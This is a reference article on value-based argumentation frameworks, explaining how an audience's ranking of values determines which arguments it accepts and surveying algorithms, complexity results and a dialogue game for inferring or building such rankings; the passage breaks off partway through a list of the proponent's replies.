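# Inferring an audience's value ordering through argumentation dialogue

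## Arguments, values and audiences

Value-based argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence research that models disagreement about what to do. Trevor Bench-Capon and colleagues at the University of Liverpool developed it from the early 2000s, drawing on legal philosophy and formal models of argument. In their models, every argument for or against an action promotes a value, such as equality, liberty or life, and the listener's ranking of those values determines which arguments the listener accepts. An observer can also infer part of a person's ranking from the arguments that person accepts. Several dialogue games and algorithms rely on this inference. Some present arguments to a person to discover how that person ranks values, and others lead a person to declare a ranking while defending a claim.

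In an example from Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, one person argues for raising income tax because it would promote social equality, and another argues against it because enterprise deserves its reward. Neither is likely to withdraw their argument. The first can agree that rewarding enterprise is right, but not at the expense of equality. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009), in *Abstract Argumentation and Values*, point out that two parties may expect the same consequences from a change in the tax rate and still choose differently. Suppose a third person hears both arguments, thinks both are sound, and supports the increase. Her choice shows that she ranks equality above enterprise, at least for this decision.

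The idea that an argument's force depends on its audience comes from Chaim Perelman, a philosopher of law who wrote *The New Rhetoric* with Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca. Perelman held that people disagree over a decision because they differ over which ends to consider and how much weight to give them, not because of "some error of logic or calculation". His cases came from the courts, where each side appeals to different values and the judge looks to the ones that the legislature meant to protect. When two statements of fact contradict each other, at least one is false and can be discarded. *Values 1*, ICAR's dictionary entry on Perelman's theory, explains that a conflict between values cannot be settled this way, so the values have to be ranked.

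Perelman used "audience" to mean the people a speaker wants to persuade, and a speaker with several audiences may need several arguments. Bench-Capon and Atkinson illustrate this with the British Conservative Party's tax cuts for high earners in the 1980s. At party conferences, which were full of high earners, it was enough to say that people deserved to keep more of what they earned. For the rest of the country, the party argued that the benefits would trickle down to everyone. Bench-Capon and Atkinson take Margaret Thatcher's two re-elections as proof that this second argument worked, but the evidence is thin because elections depend on much besides tax. The example does show that a speaker needs to know how an audience ranks values, which the speaker often does not know. Bench-Capon's *Agreeing to Differ* allows for the possibility that this ranking can emerge only during the conversation.

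### Frameworks and successful attacks

The formal model begins with Phan Minh Dung's 1995 proposal to study arguments without considering their content or internal structure. An argumentation framework is a set of arguments X and a set A of ordered pairs of those arguments, where (x, y) means that x attacks y. In Dung's framework every attack succeeds, which suits disputes about facts better than disputes about policy questions such as tax.

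*Audiences in argumentation frameworks* (Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne, 2007) adds a finite set of values V and a function, written val here, that assigns one value to each argument, giving a value-based argumentation framework (VAF). A value in this sense is a good that people want for its own sake, not a score for how strong or probable an argument is. Values also differ from goals. Bench-Capon and Atkinson give the full pattern of a practical argument: in circumstances R, someone should perform action A, to bring about circumstances S, which realise goal G, which promotes value V. Two people travelling to a conference in Paris share the goal of getting there, but they can still disagree over whether to take the train, which promotes comfort, or the plane, which promotes speed.

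An audience is a set of value preferences, each of the form "v ranks above w". The preferences must be consistent, meaning that after adding everything that follows by transitivity (if v ranks above w and w above u, then v ranks above u), no two values rank above each other. The set need not cover every pair. For example, with three values a, b and c, an audience that ranks a above b and c above b leaves the order of a and c open, so it is compatible with two complete orderings. An audience with no preferences is compatible with all k! complete orderings of k values, which is 2 for two values and 120 for five.

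For a given audience, x successfully attacks y if and only if

(x, y) ∈ A and it is not the case that val(y) > val(x),

where > is the audience's ranking. An attack therefore fails only when the audience positively ranks the target's value above the attacker's. It succeeds if the attacker's value ranks higher, and it also succeeds if both arguments promote the same value or if the audience has no view on how the two values compare.

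The successful attacks determine which arguments the audience accepts. A set of arguments is admissible if no member successfully attacks another and every argument that successfully attacks a member is successfully attacked by some member in turn. The accepted set is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. The literature uses Dung's term for it, preferred extension. A framework may have several preferred extensions, but if the audience ranks every value and no cycle of attacks stays within a single value, it has exactly one, and that one is not empty.

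Atkinson and Bench-Capon prove this in *Value-based Argumentation*. Because cycles within a single value are ruled out, every cycle of attacks includes an argument with the cycle's lowest-ranked value that attacks an argument with a higher value. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. Once no cycles remain, the accepted set can be found by accepting every argument that faces no successful attack, removing everything those arguments successfully attack, and repeating with what is left. The work grows only in proportion to the number of arguments and attacks. Bench-Capon and colleagues, in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, do not think ruling out single-value cycles is a great restriction. They regard an odd cycle of that kind as a paradox and an even one as a dilemma, and treat either as a sign that the framework was set up badly.

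The tax dispute fits this scheme, though the result depends on which argument attacks which. Let T be the argument for the rise and E the argument against it. If each attacks the other, an audience that puts equality first accepts only T and an audience that puts enterprise first accepts only E, so an observer can infer the ranking from either answer. If only E attacks T, the audience that puts equality first accepts both, since the attack on T fails and nothing attacks E. The audience that puts enterprise first still accepts only E. Because both audiences now accept E, an observer can infer the ranking only from whether they accept T.

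An accepted set can contain both an argument and its attacker. People often speak this way, for example when they say that taxes should go up even though that will discourage some enterprise. An audience that accepts both arguments cannot act on everything it accepts, so it acts on the arguments that do not fail in any of their attacks, which here means T.

Bench-Capon and Atkinson give factual arguments a value of their own, truth, and require every audience to rank it above all others. Otherwise, an audience could reject a factual argument by ranking another value above truth. If there is a train strike, for example, nobody can go to Paris by train, however much they care about comfort.

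### Arguments that every ordering accepts, and arguments that only some do

Each argument in a framework falls into one of three classes. It is objectively acceptable if it belongs to the accepted set under every complete ordering of the values, subjectively acceptable if it does under some but not all, and indefensible if it does under none. In some papers, the subjectively acceptable arguments include the objectively acceptable ones, but the narrower sense is more convenient for inference. An argument that nothing attacks is always objectively acceptable.

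Objective acceptability recalls Perelman's distinction between persuasive and convincing argument. As quoted in *Perelman’s Universal Audience* (2002), he calls argument persuasive if it is offered as valid only for a particular audience, and convincing if it is meant to win "every rational being". The formal notion is more modest. It covers every ranking of the values in one framework, but only for listeners who already agree on what the arguments are and which attacks which. The term "universal audience" can also mislead, because in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks* it means the audience with no value preferences, which is very different from Perelman's.

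A cycle of three arguments shows that an argument can be under attack and still be objectively acceptable. In Modgil and Bench-Capon's version, from *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, A5 promotes life, while A6 and A7 promote property. A6 attacks A5, A7 attacks A6, and A5 attacks A7. The paper doesn't give the arguments any wording.

Suppose first that the audience ranks life above property. A6's attack on A5 fails because A5 has the higher value. Nothing else attacks A5, so the audience accepts it. A5's attack on A7 succeeds, so the audience rejects A7. A7 was the only attacker of A6, so the audience also accepts A6, and the accepted set is {A5, A6}.

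Now suppose the audience ranks property above life. A5's attack on A7 then fails, and since nothing else attacks A7, the audience accepts it. A7's attack on A6 succeeds because both promote property, so the audience rejects A6. A6 was the only attacker of A5, so the audience accepts A5 too. The accepted set is {A5, A7}.

The audience accepts A5 under either value ordering. If life ranks higher, the attack on A5 fails, and if property ranks higher, the attack would succeed, but A7 defeats the attacker. Bench-Capon proved more generally in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* that in any three-argument cycle with two values, the argument whose value differs from the other two is objectively acceptable.

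For someone trying to learn the ordering, the three arguments are therefore of very unequal use:

| Argument | Orderings left if the person accepts it | Orderings left if the person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| A5 (life) | both | neither |
| A6 (property) | life above property | property above life |
| A7 (property) | property above life | life above property |

Accepting A6 or A7 shows how a person ranks life and property, whereas accepting A5 does not. A6 and A7 are discriminating arguments, meaning that a reply to them rules out some of the orderings still possible. A person who accepts A6 must rank life higher, even though A6 itself promotes property, because A6 survives only if A5 defeats A7, and A5 can do that only if property does not outrank life. An observer who assumed that the accepted argument promotes the person's highest value would therefore infer the wrong ordering.

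No complete ordering of the values is consistent with rejecting A5. Someone who rejects it may have made a mistake, may see the attacks differently, or may not have ranked the two values. If the audience has no preference between life and property, all three attacks succeed and the cycle behaves as it would in Dung's framework. No argument in the cycle can then be defended against its attacker, so the accepted set is empty. An objectively acceptable argument is thus acceptable under every complete ranking of the values, but not necessarily to someone who has not ranked them.

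Whether a dialogue can reveal an audience's value ordering depends on how values are arranged around a cycle of attacks, as well as on which values occur. Bench-Capon's *Agreeing to Differ* compares two cycles of four arguments, a, b, c and d, each attacking the next and d attacking a. In the first, the two values alternate. An audience that prefers the value of a and c accepts those two, and an audience with the opposite preference accepts b and d, so a single reply about any of the four reveals the ordering. In the second, a and b share one value and c and d share the other. Both audiences then accept a and c, so their replies about the four arguments cannot reveal how they rank the values.

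### Inferring an ordering, forming one and committing to one

The philosopher John Searle doubted that people usually start with the ranking of values that all of this assumes. He argued that rational people disagree about what to do even with perfect information because beliefs have to fit the world as it is, whereas people deciding what to do try to make the world fit what they want, and they want different things. He accepted that such disagreement could be explained afterwards by saying that each person started with a ranking of values, but he thought this was mistaken as a description of how people decide, because preferences "are typically the product of practical reasoning", meaning reasoning about what to do. On this view, the ranking results from that reasoning and cannot be one of its inputs.

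The Liverpool group used this to motivate its method. If people seldom start with a ranking, a model that requires one at the outset is unrealistic, as Modgil and Bench-Capon say, and a dialogue game should produce the ranking as it proceeds. Searle's claim is philosophical, not an experimental result, and according to the review of *Rationality in Action* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his book misdescribes what the classical theory of rationality says about preferences. The 2007 paper by Bench-Capon and colleagues also follows Searle only in part, adding that people rarely enter a debate with an open mind. A politician drafting a manifesto may already know that it must not propose higher taxes and must include certain core aims, and will accept other arguments as far as they help. Such a person has firm views about particular conclusions before having a settled view about values.

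A dialogue can achieve different things depending on whether the audience has ranked its values beforehand, and researchers have studied three separate tasks.

Dialogue can be used to infer a value ordering that an audience already has. Dunne, Doutre and Bench-Capon, in *Discovering Inconsistency through Examination Dialogues*, model oral examinations, cross-examinations and political interviews, in which a questioner asks for a respondent's view of one argument after another and the respondent accepts, denies or declines to comment. The questioner wants to find out the respondent's position or show that it is inconsistent, and may not want to change it. Their example is a cycle of the same form as A5, A6 and A7. No ranking of the two values permits the respondent to deny the argument whose value the other two don't share, so a respondent who denies it has already lost.

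The observer can sometimes infer the ordering without asking questions. Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe their earlier reconstruction of *Pierson v. Post*, an 1805 New York case. Post was hunting a fox with hounds on unoccupied land when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The arguments for Post included the public benefit of fox hunting and the protection of profitable enterprise. The argument for Pierson was the need for clear law, since giving ownership to whoever was merely in pursuit would invite endless litigation. The court found for Pierson, so on this reconstruction it ranked clarity above the values on Post's side. The inference holds only to the extent that the reconstruction captures the arguments that persuaded the judges.

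A second task is to help someone form an ordering. Here Bench-Capon and Atkinson return to the journey to Paris, with themselves, Trevor and Katie, as the travellers. Each has an argument for the train, which is comfortable, and one for the plane, which is fast. There are two further arguments, for both taking the train and for both taking the plane, since travelling alone is boring. Suppose that both of them care most about avoiding boredom, and that after that Katie prefers comfort and Trevor speed. The framework then has two accepted sets, one with both on the train and one with both on the plane, and nothing in either ranking decides between them. (The two arguments about boredom attack each other and share a value, the sort of cycle that spoils uniqueness.)

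On seeing this, Katie may decide that comfort matters more to her than company after all. That leaves a single accepted set, with both on the train. Trevor must now go along with it or decide that speed matters more to him than company, in which case they travel separately. Neither final ranking existed at the outset for anyone to discover, because each formed when Katie or Trevor saw what the earlier ranking led to. The two researchers invented the story, so it illustrates how preferences could emerge but is not evidence that they do.

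The third task is to lead someone to commit to an ordering. A commitment is an argument or value preference that a party has declared in the dialogue and must respect until withdrawing it. *Asking the Right Question* (Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne, 2008) uses the three-argument cycle to show how a questioner can get a respondent to make one. Asking whether the respondent accepts A5 reveals nothing about their ordering, since everyone can say yes. The questioner should instead ask how the respondent defends A5 against A6. A respondent who wants to defend A5 must either say that A6 does not defeat it, which commits them to ranking life above property, or say that A7 defeats A6. The second answer commits them to ranking property above life, because A7 can defeat A6 only if it withstands A5.

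A commitment obtained in this way is a public act, and does not by itself show what the person would choose elsewhere. The respondent may have held the preference for years, formed it on hearing the question, or picked the more convenient answer, and the words would be the same in each case. An examiner who wants consistency can accept any of these, since the commitment binds the respondent for the rest of the dialogue, but someone who wants to know what the respondent valued beforehand needs a reason to think the preference existed before the question.

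## Working out a value ordering from the arguments someone accepts

An observer who knows how an audience ranks every value can quickly work out which arguments the audience accepts. To learn the ranking itself, the observer starts with the framework, including the value each argument promotes, and a list of every argument a person accepts, then looks for an ordering under which the person would accept exactly those arguments. Dunne and Bench-Capon gave an algorithm for this, FIND AUDIENCE, in *Identifying Audience Preferences in Legal and Social Domains*, and Bench-Capon and colleagues later revised it. The algorithm treats the list as accurate, but people sometimes reply carelessly, so an observer has to allow for that when choosing what to ask.

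### The FIND AUDIENCE algorithm

The algorithm takes a VAF and a set S of accepted arguments, and builds up a set of preferences:

1. Start with no preferences.
2. For every pair of arguments in S where x attacks y, report failure if they promote the same value. Otherwise add the preference val(y) > val(x).
3. Add every preference that follows by transitivity.
4. Report failure if two values now rank above each other.
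5. Go through the arguments outside S. For each such argument z:
   - (a) If some member of S promotes the same value as z, look for a member y of S that attacks z and whose value the preferences so far do not rank below val(z). Report failure if there is none.
   - (b) If no member of S promotes that value, choose any member y of S that attacks z and add val(y) > val(z). Report failure if there is none.
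6. Add every preference that follows by transitivity.
7. Return the preferences.

Step 2 finds the preferences a person must have to accept both an argument and its attacker. Step 5 relies on the fact that an audience ranking every value rejects an argument only if some accepted argument successfully attacks it. Every argument outside S therefore needs a successful attacker inside S.

Dunne and Bench-Capon discuss a moral dilemma that shows the steps at work. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and can save his life only by breaking into the house of Carla, another diabetic, and using hers. There are four arguments:

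- Danger: Hal should not take the insulin, because he may endanger Carla's life.
- Need: Hal can take it, because otherwise he will die, and the threat to Carla is only potential.
- Ownership: Hal cannot take it, because it belongs to Carla.
- Replacement: Hal can replace it once the emergency is over.

The danger and need arguments promote life, and the ownership and replacement arguments promote property. Need attacks danger, ownership attacks need, and replacement attacks ownership. Need also attacks replacement, because Hal would be right to save himself even if he could not replace the insulin. The paper names danger as the attacker of replacement, but its stated reason and reported accepted sets fit only need. Need, ownership and replacement form the same cycle as A5, A6 and A7, but here the arguments are spelled out.

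Suppose someone accepts need and ownership and rejects the rest. Ownership attacks need, so step 2 adds life above property. Need attacks both rejected arguments, and the preferences so far block neither attack, so step 5 finds no problem. The algorithm correctly returns life above property. If the person accepts need and replacement instead, step 2 adds property above life, because need attacks replacement.

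Bench-Capon and colleagues claim that whenever the algorithm returns preferences, every complete ordering compatible with them has S as its accepted set, and that it reports failure only if no such preferences exist. They also claim that it runs in time O(|X|²), so the work grows at most with the square of the number of arguments. This bound is reasonable for the pairs of arguments that steps 2 and 5 examine, but it leaves out the time needed to add transitive preferences. With standard methods, that time can grow with the cube of the number of values, which can exceed the quadratic bound when a framework has many values. With 1,000 arguments, for example, the cube is larger once there are more than 100 values.

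### The gap in step 5a

The claim about compatible orderings fails in a framework with three arguments, p, q and r. Arguments p and r promote value A, q promotes value B, and the only attack is from q to r. A person accepts p and q and rejects r.

Neither accepted argument attacks the other, so step 2 adds no preference. Since r promotes the same value as p, step 5a applies, and the algorithm looks for an accepted argument that attacks r and whose value does not already rank below A. It finds q, so it adds no preference here either. The algorithm returns no preferences, which by the theorem means that both orderings of A and B explain the person's list. But if A ranks above B, q's attack on r fails and the person should accept r as well, so only ranking B above A gives the accepted set {p, q}.

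Step 5a checks only whether the preferences found so far block the attack, so someone who then completes the ordering may add a preference that does block it. Step 5b avoids this by adding the preference it relies on. The earlier version of the algorithm has the same problem as step 5a. It ends by choosing any complete ordering that fits, so it could return A above B.

The algorithm can also return an answer when no complete ordering works. Suppose p attacks a fourth argument, s, which promotes B, and the person still accepts only p and q. Rejecting r now requires B above A, and rejecting s requires A above B, yet the algorithm again returns no preferences. This answer fits only a person who has not ranked A and B, for whom every attack succeeds and the accepted set is {p, q}.

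This affects the use Dunne and Bench-Capon had in mind, in which someone in a dispute knows which arguments he wants to accept but is unsure how he ranks his values. Before speaking, he runs the algorithm on those arguments. If they are the accepted set under an ordering he is willing to hold, he should stay silent. Otherwise he should look for a new argument that would make them the accepted set under such an ordering. In the three-argument example he would stay silent, believing he did not need a view on A and B, and would not learn that anyone who ranks A above B accepts r.

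Step 5a could be repaired by having it add the preference it relies on, here B above A. That works for three arguments, but it can fail when a rejected argument has several attackers. This can happen if p, q, r and s are joined by an argument t, which has a third value C and attacks r, and the person accepts p, q and t. Either q or t could account for the rejection of r. If the algorithm picks q, it adds B above A, which contradicts the A above B that it needs for s, and it reports failure. If it picks t, it adds C above A and succeeds with the ordering C, A, B. An algorithm that picks attackers arbitrarily would have to go back and try others.

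### Building the ordering from the top

Ranking the values from the highest down removes the need to go back. This repair and the examples in the last few paragraphs are original to this reference.

First check that no accepted argument attacks another that promotes the same value, and that some accepted argument attacks each rejected one. If either check fails, no ordering explains the list. Then place the values one at a time, starting with the highest. A value v may go next if it meets two conditions:

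- Whenever an accepted argument that promotes v attacks another accepted argument, the target's value already has a place.
- For every rejected argument that promotes v, some accepted argument attacks it whose value is v or already has a place.

Continue until every value has a place. If at some point no remaining value may go next, no complete ordering explains the list.

In the five-argument example, A cannot go first because the attackers of r promote B and C. B cannot go first either, because the only attacker of s promotes A. C can go first because no rejected argument promotes it and t attacks no accepted argument. With C first, A can come second because t attacks r. B comes last because p attacks s.

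An ordering built this way explains the list. The first condition makes every attack between accepted arguments fail, and the second ensures that each rejected argument faces a successful attack from an accepted one. The accepted arguments therefore defend themselves, and adding any other argument would create a conflict. A complete ordering has only one accepted set, so that set is S.

The procedure never has to undo a choice, because both conditions require only that certain values already have places. Placing another value can help to meet them but can never break them, so a value that may go next now may still go next later. If some complete ordering explains the list, the procedure cannot stop early. While any values remain unplaced, the one highest in that ordering may go next, because all the values above it have places, and those values are enough for it to meet both conditions.

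A program can keep a count of each value's unmet requirements and reduce the counts whenever it places a value. It then handles each attack only a fixed number of times and never has to work out transitive preferences. Its running time grows with the number of arguments plus the number of attacks, which is within the quadratic bound that Bench-Capon and colleagues claimed.

### Why several orderings often fit

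A full list of accepted arguments often leaves several orderings possible. Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, give a small example about a city development project. Arguments a and b concern sustainability, c and d economics, and e and f traffic. The attacks are b on a, a on d and e, c on d, d on b, and f on c. The six possible orderings produce only three accepted sets:

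| Accepted arguments | Orderings that produce them, highest value first |
|---|---|
| b, c, e, f | sustainability, economics, traffic |
| | economics, sustainability, traffic |
| | economics, traffic, sustainability |
| b, d, e, f | sustainability, traffic, economics |
| | traffic, sustainability, economics |
| a, d, e, f | traffic, economics, sustainability |

A person who accepts b, c, e and f ranks economics above traffic, but sustainability could rank anywhere, even though the person has accepted one sustainability argument and rejected another. Someone who accepts b, d, e and f ranks economics last. Only the set containing a identifies the whole ordering.

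An observer can sometimes rule out orderings without being sure of any single preference. In the five-argument example without s, the person rejects r, which promotes A, and accepts both of its attackers, which promote B and C. This rules out the two orderings with A at the top, but the remaining four do not all agree on any pair of values. An algorithm that returns B above A has found a preference that is enough to explain the list, but the person may not hold it, because C above A would also explain the list.

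The procedure for building an ordering from the top can also show which preferences are certain. Testing whether every fitting ordering ranks v above w means running it again with the extra rule that w must be placed before v. If it gets stuck, no fitting ordering ranks w above v, so they all rank v above w. For five values this takes at most 20 extra runs. If a pair fails the test in both directions, the same list cannot settle its order. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour, has a similar problem, because many goals can explain the same behaviour.

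### When the observer knows only some of the accepted arguments

FIND AUDIENCE needs the complete list of arguments someone accepts. If someone says only that Hal can take the insulin because otherwise he will die, the set contains need alone and the algorithm reports failure, even though need is objectively acceptable. It fails because anyone with a complete value ordering also accepts either ownership or replacement. Bench-Capon and colleagues make the general point that a failure does not show that the arguments in the set are indefensible.

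They also describe a variant for a set that only has to defend itself, in other words an admissible set, which may leave out other arguments that the person accepts. In the variant, step 5 considers only those outside arguments that attack a member of the set. As printed, this is too strict, because it requires the set to attack each of them in return. In the tax example where only the argument from enterprise attacks the argument for a tax rise, someone who accepts the rise needs no counterattack, because ranking equality above enterprise is enough to make the attack fail. The variant reports failure all the same. The top-down procedure can handle this case with a different second condition: each outside attacker with the value being placed must either have a successful attacker in the set or attack only members whose values already have places. This condition too becomes easier to meet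 as more values get places, so the procedure still never has to undo a choice. (This adaptation is also this reference's own working.)

The problem becomes much harder when the observer knows that a person accepts one argument but not which others they use to defend it. Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that deciding whether at least one complete ordering makes a given argument acceptable is NP-complete. A proposed ordering is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Deciding whether every ordering makes the argument acceptable is equally hard (co-NP-complete).

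In the city project, suppose an observer hears only that someone accepts a. Argument b attacks a and promotes the same value, so the attack succeeds under any ordering, and the person must also accept d, the only attacker of b. For d to defeat b, economics must not rank below sustainability. Argument c attacks d and promotes the same value as d, so the person must also accept f, the only attacker of c, and traffic must not rank below economics. Nothing attacks f, so the ordering is traffic, economics, sustainability. Each argument here has only one possible defender. In a larger framework, an argument may have several, each of which may need its own defenders and may require preferences that conflict with those needed elsewhere. The observer may then have to try many combinations. A full list of accepted arguments avoids this because it already shows which defenders the person accepts.

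Trying every ordering soon becomes impractical, since ten values have 3,628,800 of them. Kim and colleagues asked whether simpler frameworks make the problem easier. If every argument has a value of its own, any argument is acceptable to someone who ranks its value first. Dunne had shown that the problem is hard with three arguments per value and conjectured that it is easy with two. Kim and colleagues disproved this, showing that it is still NP-hard with at most two arguments per value and only one attack between arguments that share a value. It becomes easy with at most two arguments per value if the arguments also divide into two groups with no attacks inside either group. They also found a method for frameworks whose graph of attacks and shared values is close enough to a tree, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the framework.

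### Listing every set of preferences that fits

Instead of looking for one ordering, some algorithms list all the preferences that could explain an accepted set. Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos (2024), in *An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation*, do this for preferences between individual arguments, without using values. Their algorithm takes a set of accepted arguments that do not attack each other, and applies three rules:

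- If a rejected argument attacks an accepted one, and no other accepted argument defends it, the accepted argument ranks above its attacker.
- If an accepted argument attacks a rejected one that does not attack it back, the accepted argument ranks above it or level with it.
- If another accepted argument defends an accepted argument against an attacker, the defended argument and the attacker may rank in any order, or level.

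In their example, a and c both attack b, c and d attack each other, and d attacks e. For the accepted set {a, c, e}, c must rank above d. a and c must each rank above or level with b, and e may rank above, below or level with d. This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sets of preferences. The printed pseudocode would give four, because it counts an argument as a defender only if nothing attacks it. Since d attacks c, the pseudocode treats e as undefended and requires e to rank above d.

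The list includes only the rankings that the three rules allow. Each of them places both a and c at least level with b, although one successful attack is enough to reject b. The list therefore omits the ranking with c above b, b above a and c above d, which also leads to accepting {a, c, e}. The same kind of choice between attackers made it unsafe to add preferences in step 5a.

Mahesar and colleagues also compare the lists for two accepted sets to find preferences that appear in only one of them. The preference for c over d separates {a, c, e} from {a, d}. The comparison also picks out c over b, but only because the list for {a, d} doesn't rank c against b, so someone who accepts {a, d} could also prefer c to b.

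The number of possible sets of preferences grows exponentially with the number of arguments. In tests on randomly generated frameworks, listing them all became impractical above 12 arguments for one definition of an accepted set (the grounded extension) and above 16 for two others (preferred and stable). A faster algorithm returns a single set of preferences, choosing at random wherever the rules allow several options. It took no more than a millisecond on frameworks of up to 60 arguments. The researchers check each result by applying the preferences to the framework and seeing whether this produces the original accepted set. A match confirms that the preferences would explain what the person accepts, but not that the person holds them.

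Preferences between arguments do not always translate into preferences between values, because a value ordering ranks all arguments that share a value together. In the example with p, q, r and s, ranking q above r and p above s explains why someone accepts only p and q. That ranking of the four arguments is consistent, but a value ordering that produced it would have to put B above A and A above B.

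The same group applied the method to structured arguments in *Preference Elicitation in Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos, 2020). In assumption-based argumentation, an argument is a deduction from assumptions, which are premises open to challenge, and the preferences hold between the assumptions. In their example, a journey recommendation system offers Alice travel by ground or by air. The assumptions of a train and an air-conditioned vehicle together support going by ground, and those of a plane and an air-conditioned vehicle together support going by air. If Alice chooses the ground, the algorithm lists six sets of preferences that could explain her choice. Its running time is again exponential in the worst case.

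Three of the six sets are inconsistent. One, for example, ranks the plane level with air-conditioning and air-conditioning level with the train, but ranks the train above the plane. The paper lists a tie between train and plane as compatible with either choice, but that tie appears only in the inconsistent sets. The three consistent sets all rank the train above the plane, so within this framework Alice's choice establishes that preference. She may rank air-conditioning level with the train, level with the plane, or between the two.

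### Explaining why people disagree about which attacks succeed

An observer can also ask people which attacks succeed rather than which arguments they accept. This is more direct evidence about values, because each answer shows whether the person ranks the target's value above the attacker's. In *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues (2016) study such judgements from several people who disagree. They ask whether a single framework, with one value for each argument and a separate ordering for each person, could produce all the judgements. If so, the people may disagree only about how to rank values. If not, they may also disagree about what the arguments mean or which values the arguments promote.

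When the framework is known and the observer may assign values freely, one person's judgements have such an explanation if three conditions hold. She must not report a successful attack that is missing from the framework. The attacks that she says fail must not form a cycle. If they form a chain, with x failing against y and y failing against z, she must not say that x successfully attacks z, because these failures mean that she ranks z's value above y's and y's above x's.

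Such judgements can also show that someone has not ranked all the values. Suppose x attacks both y and z, and y attacks z. A person says that x's attack on y and y's attack on z succeed, but x's attack on z fails. The failed attack means that she ranks z's value above x's. Under a complete ordering, the two successful attacks would put x's value at least level with y's, and y's at least level with z's, so x's value could not be below z's. Her judgements are therefore consistent only if she has not ranked y's value against either x's or z's.

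When several people disagree, the shared framework must contain every attack that any of them thinks succeeds, since a value ordering can make an attack fail but cannot create one. Airiau and colleagues show that no other attacks are needed, so an observer can combine everyone's successful attacks and then test, for each person separately, whether a value ordering can explain which attacks that person thinks succeed. Some disagreements fail this test. Suppose one person thinks that x successfully attacks y, y attacks z and z attacks x, while another thinks that none of these attacks succeeds. The second person would have to rank y's value above x's, z's above y's and x's above z's, which no ordering allows.

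These tests run in polynomial time whether or not the observer knows the framework, the values or both. The problem becomes NP-complete if people may have considered different arguments and the explanation may use only a limited number of values, where the limit is three or more. The proof relates the problem to colouring a graph so that no two connected points have the same colour, with values as the colours. The 2016 paper leaves open whether the problem is also NP-complete with a limit of two, and whether it is easier when everyone considers the same arguments.

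Airiau and colleagues suggest using the test in online debates to detect when a disagreement cannot be only about values. If one participant says that x defeats y, another says that y defeats x, and a third says that neither defeats the other, no value ordering can explain the third participant's view, because they would have to rank each argument's value above the other's. The system could then ask the third participant whether they really think the two arguments do not conflict.

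The method of Airiau and colleagues can also start from accepted arguments, though these leave much more open. They mention a study by Tremblay and Abi-Zeid of a participatory decision about an environmental project in Québec. Tremblay and Abi-Zeid identified seven values, attached them to the arguments, and enumerated the possible frameworks and orderings to see how often they led to the decision that people had actually made. The number was overwhelming, as seven values alone have 5,040 complete orderings. Airiau and colleagues propose working out which successful attacks could lie behind the accepted arguments, then testing whether value orderings can explain those attacks. In their example, three people consider the same three arguments. One accepts only the first, another accepts the first and third, and the last accepts the first and second. There are three possible sets of successful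 attacks for one person and five for each of the others, which gives 75 combinations. The test rules out some combinations but leaves more than one.

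## A dialogue that builds a value ordering step by step

FIND AUDIENCE needs a complete list of the arguments someone accepts, and people preparing a case rarely have one. They usually know a few arguments they must keep and a few they must avoid, and have no firm view of the rest. *Explaining preferences with argument positions* (Doutre, Bench-Capon and Dunne, 2005) outlined a dialogue game for this situation, and Bench-Capon and colleagues published the full rules and proofs in 2007. The proponent defends the arguments she wants to keep, and the opponent attacks them. She can answer an attack with another argument or by declaring that she ranks one value above another. By the end, the preferences she has declared form a value ordering, usually a partial one, that she did not need to have at the start.

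### Sorting the arguments

Before the game begins, the proponent sorts the arguments of a VAF into desired, rejected and optional ones. Her position must contain all the desired arguments and none of the rejected ones, and it may contain optional arguments where they help. For example, the politician who cannot propose higher taxes would mark every argument for raising them as rejected and the arguments for his core aims as desired.

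Bench-Capon and colleagues think that legal cases divide naturally in this way. A party must accept the arguments that win its case and those that rest on well-established precedents, and must reject the arguments that would decide the case for the other side. The optional arguments come from weaker precedents and disputed interpretations. By playing the game, the party would learn which optional arguments it needs and which clashes between values the court would have to resolve in its favour.

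A set of arguments is a position if it contains the desired arguments, is admissible for at least one audience, and includes an optional argument only where that argument defends a desired one. An argument defends another by successfully attacking one of its attackers or by defending one of its defenders. The condition on optional arguments keeps out those that the proponent may well agree with but does not need. A position is therefore often smaller than the accepted set, and the proponent does not have to say what she thinks of the rest of the framework.

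The proponent opens by putting forward the desired arguments one at a time. The players then take turns, starting with the opponent, who plays a single argument on each turn. The proponent plays an argument, declares some value preferences, or does both, and any new preferences must be consistent with those she has already declared. The opponent can attack any argument she has played, not just the last one, so he can try every objection to her position one after another. The game ends when a player has no legal move on their turn, and that player loses.

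### Making the desired arguments compatible

In the first phase, the opponent looks for a desired argument that successfully attacks another desired argument. The proponent wants to keep both, so she must declare that the target's value ranks above the attacker's. If the attacker has several targets among the desired arguments, she must do this for all of them in the same move. In the tax example where only the argument from enterprise attacks the argument for a tax rise, a proponent who desires both must rank equality above enterprise.

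She loses at this point if the new preferences contradict those she has already declared, including any that follow by transitivity. She also loses if the two arguments promote the same value, since no value can rank above itself.

The proponent has no choices to make in this phase. As in step 2 of FIND AUDIENCE, anyone who keeps all the desired arguments must hold every preference the phase produces. The order in which the opponent raises the conflicts doesn't affect the result. An observer can therefore infer these preferences with some confidence, provided the framework represents the attacks correctly and the person accepts all the desired arguments.

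### Four ways to answer an attack

Once the desired arguments are compatible, the opponent may play any argument from the rest of the framework that successfully attacks an argument in the position, unless an argument in the position successfully attacks it.

The proponent's options depend on which attacks are definite. An attack is definite if the two arguments promote the same value, or if she has already ranked the attacker's value above the target's. A definite attack will succeed whatever she declares later. If she has not yet ranked the two values, an attack may succeed for now, but she can still make it fail.

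Call the opponent's argument y and its target x. Bench-Capon and colleagues give the proponent four possible replies:

- W1: add an optional argument that definitely attacks y and does not conflict with anything in the position.
- W2: declare that x's value ranks above y's. This is impossible if y's attack on x is definite.
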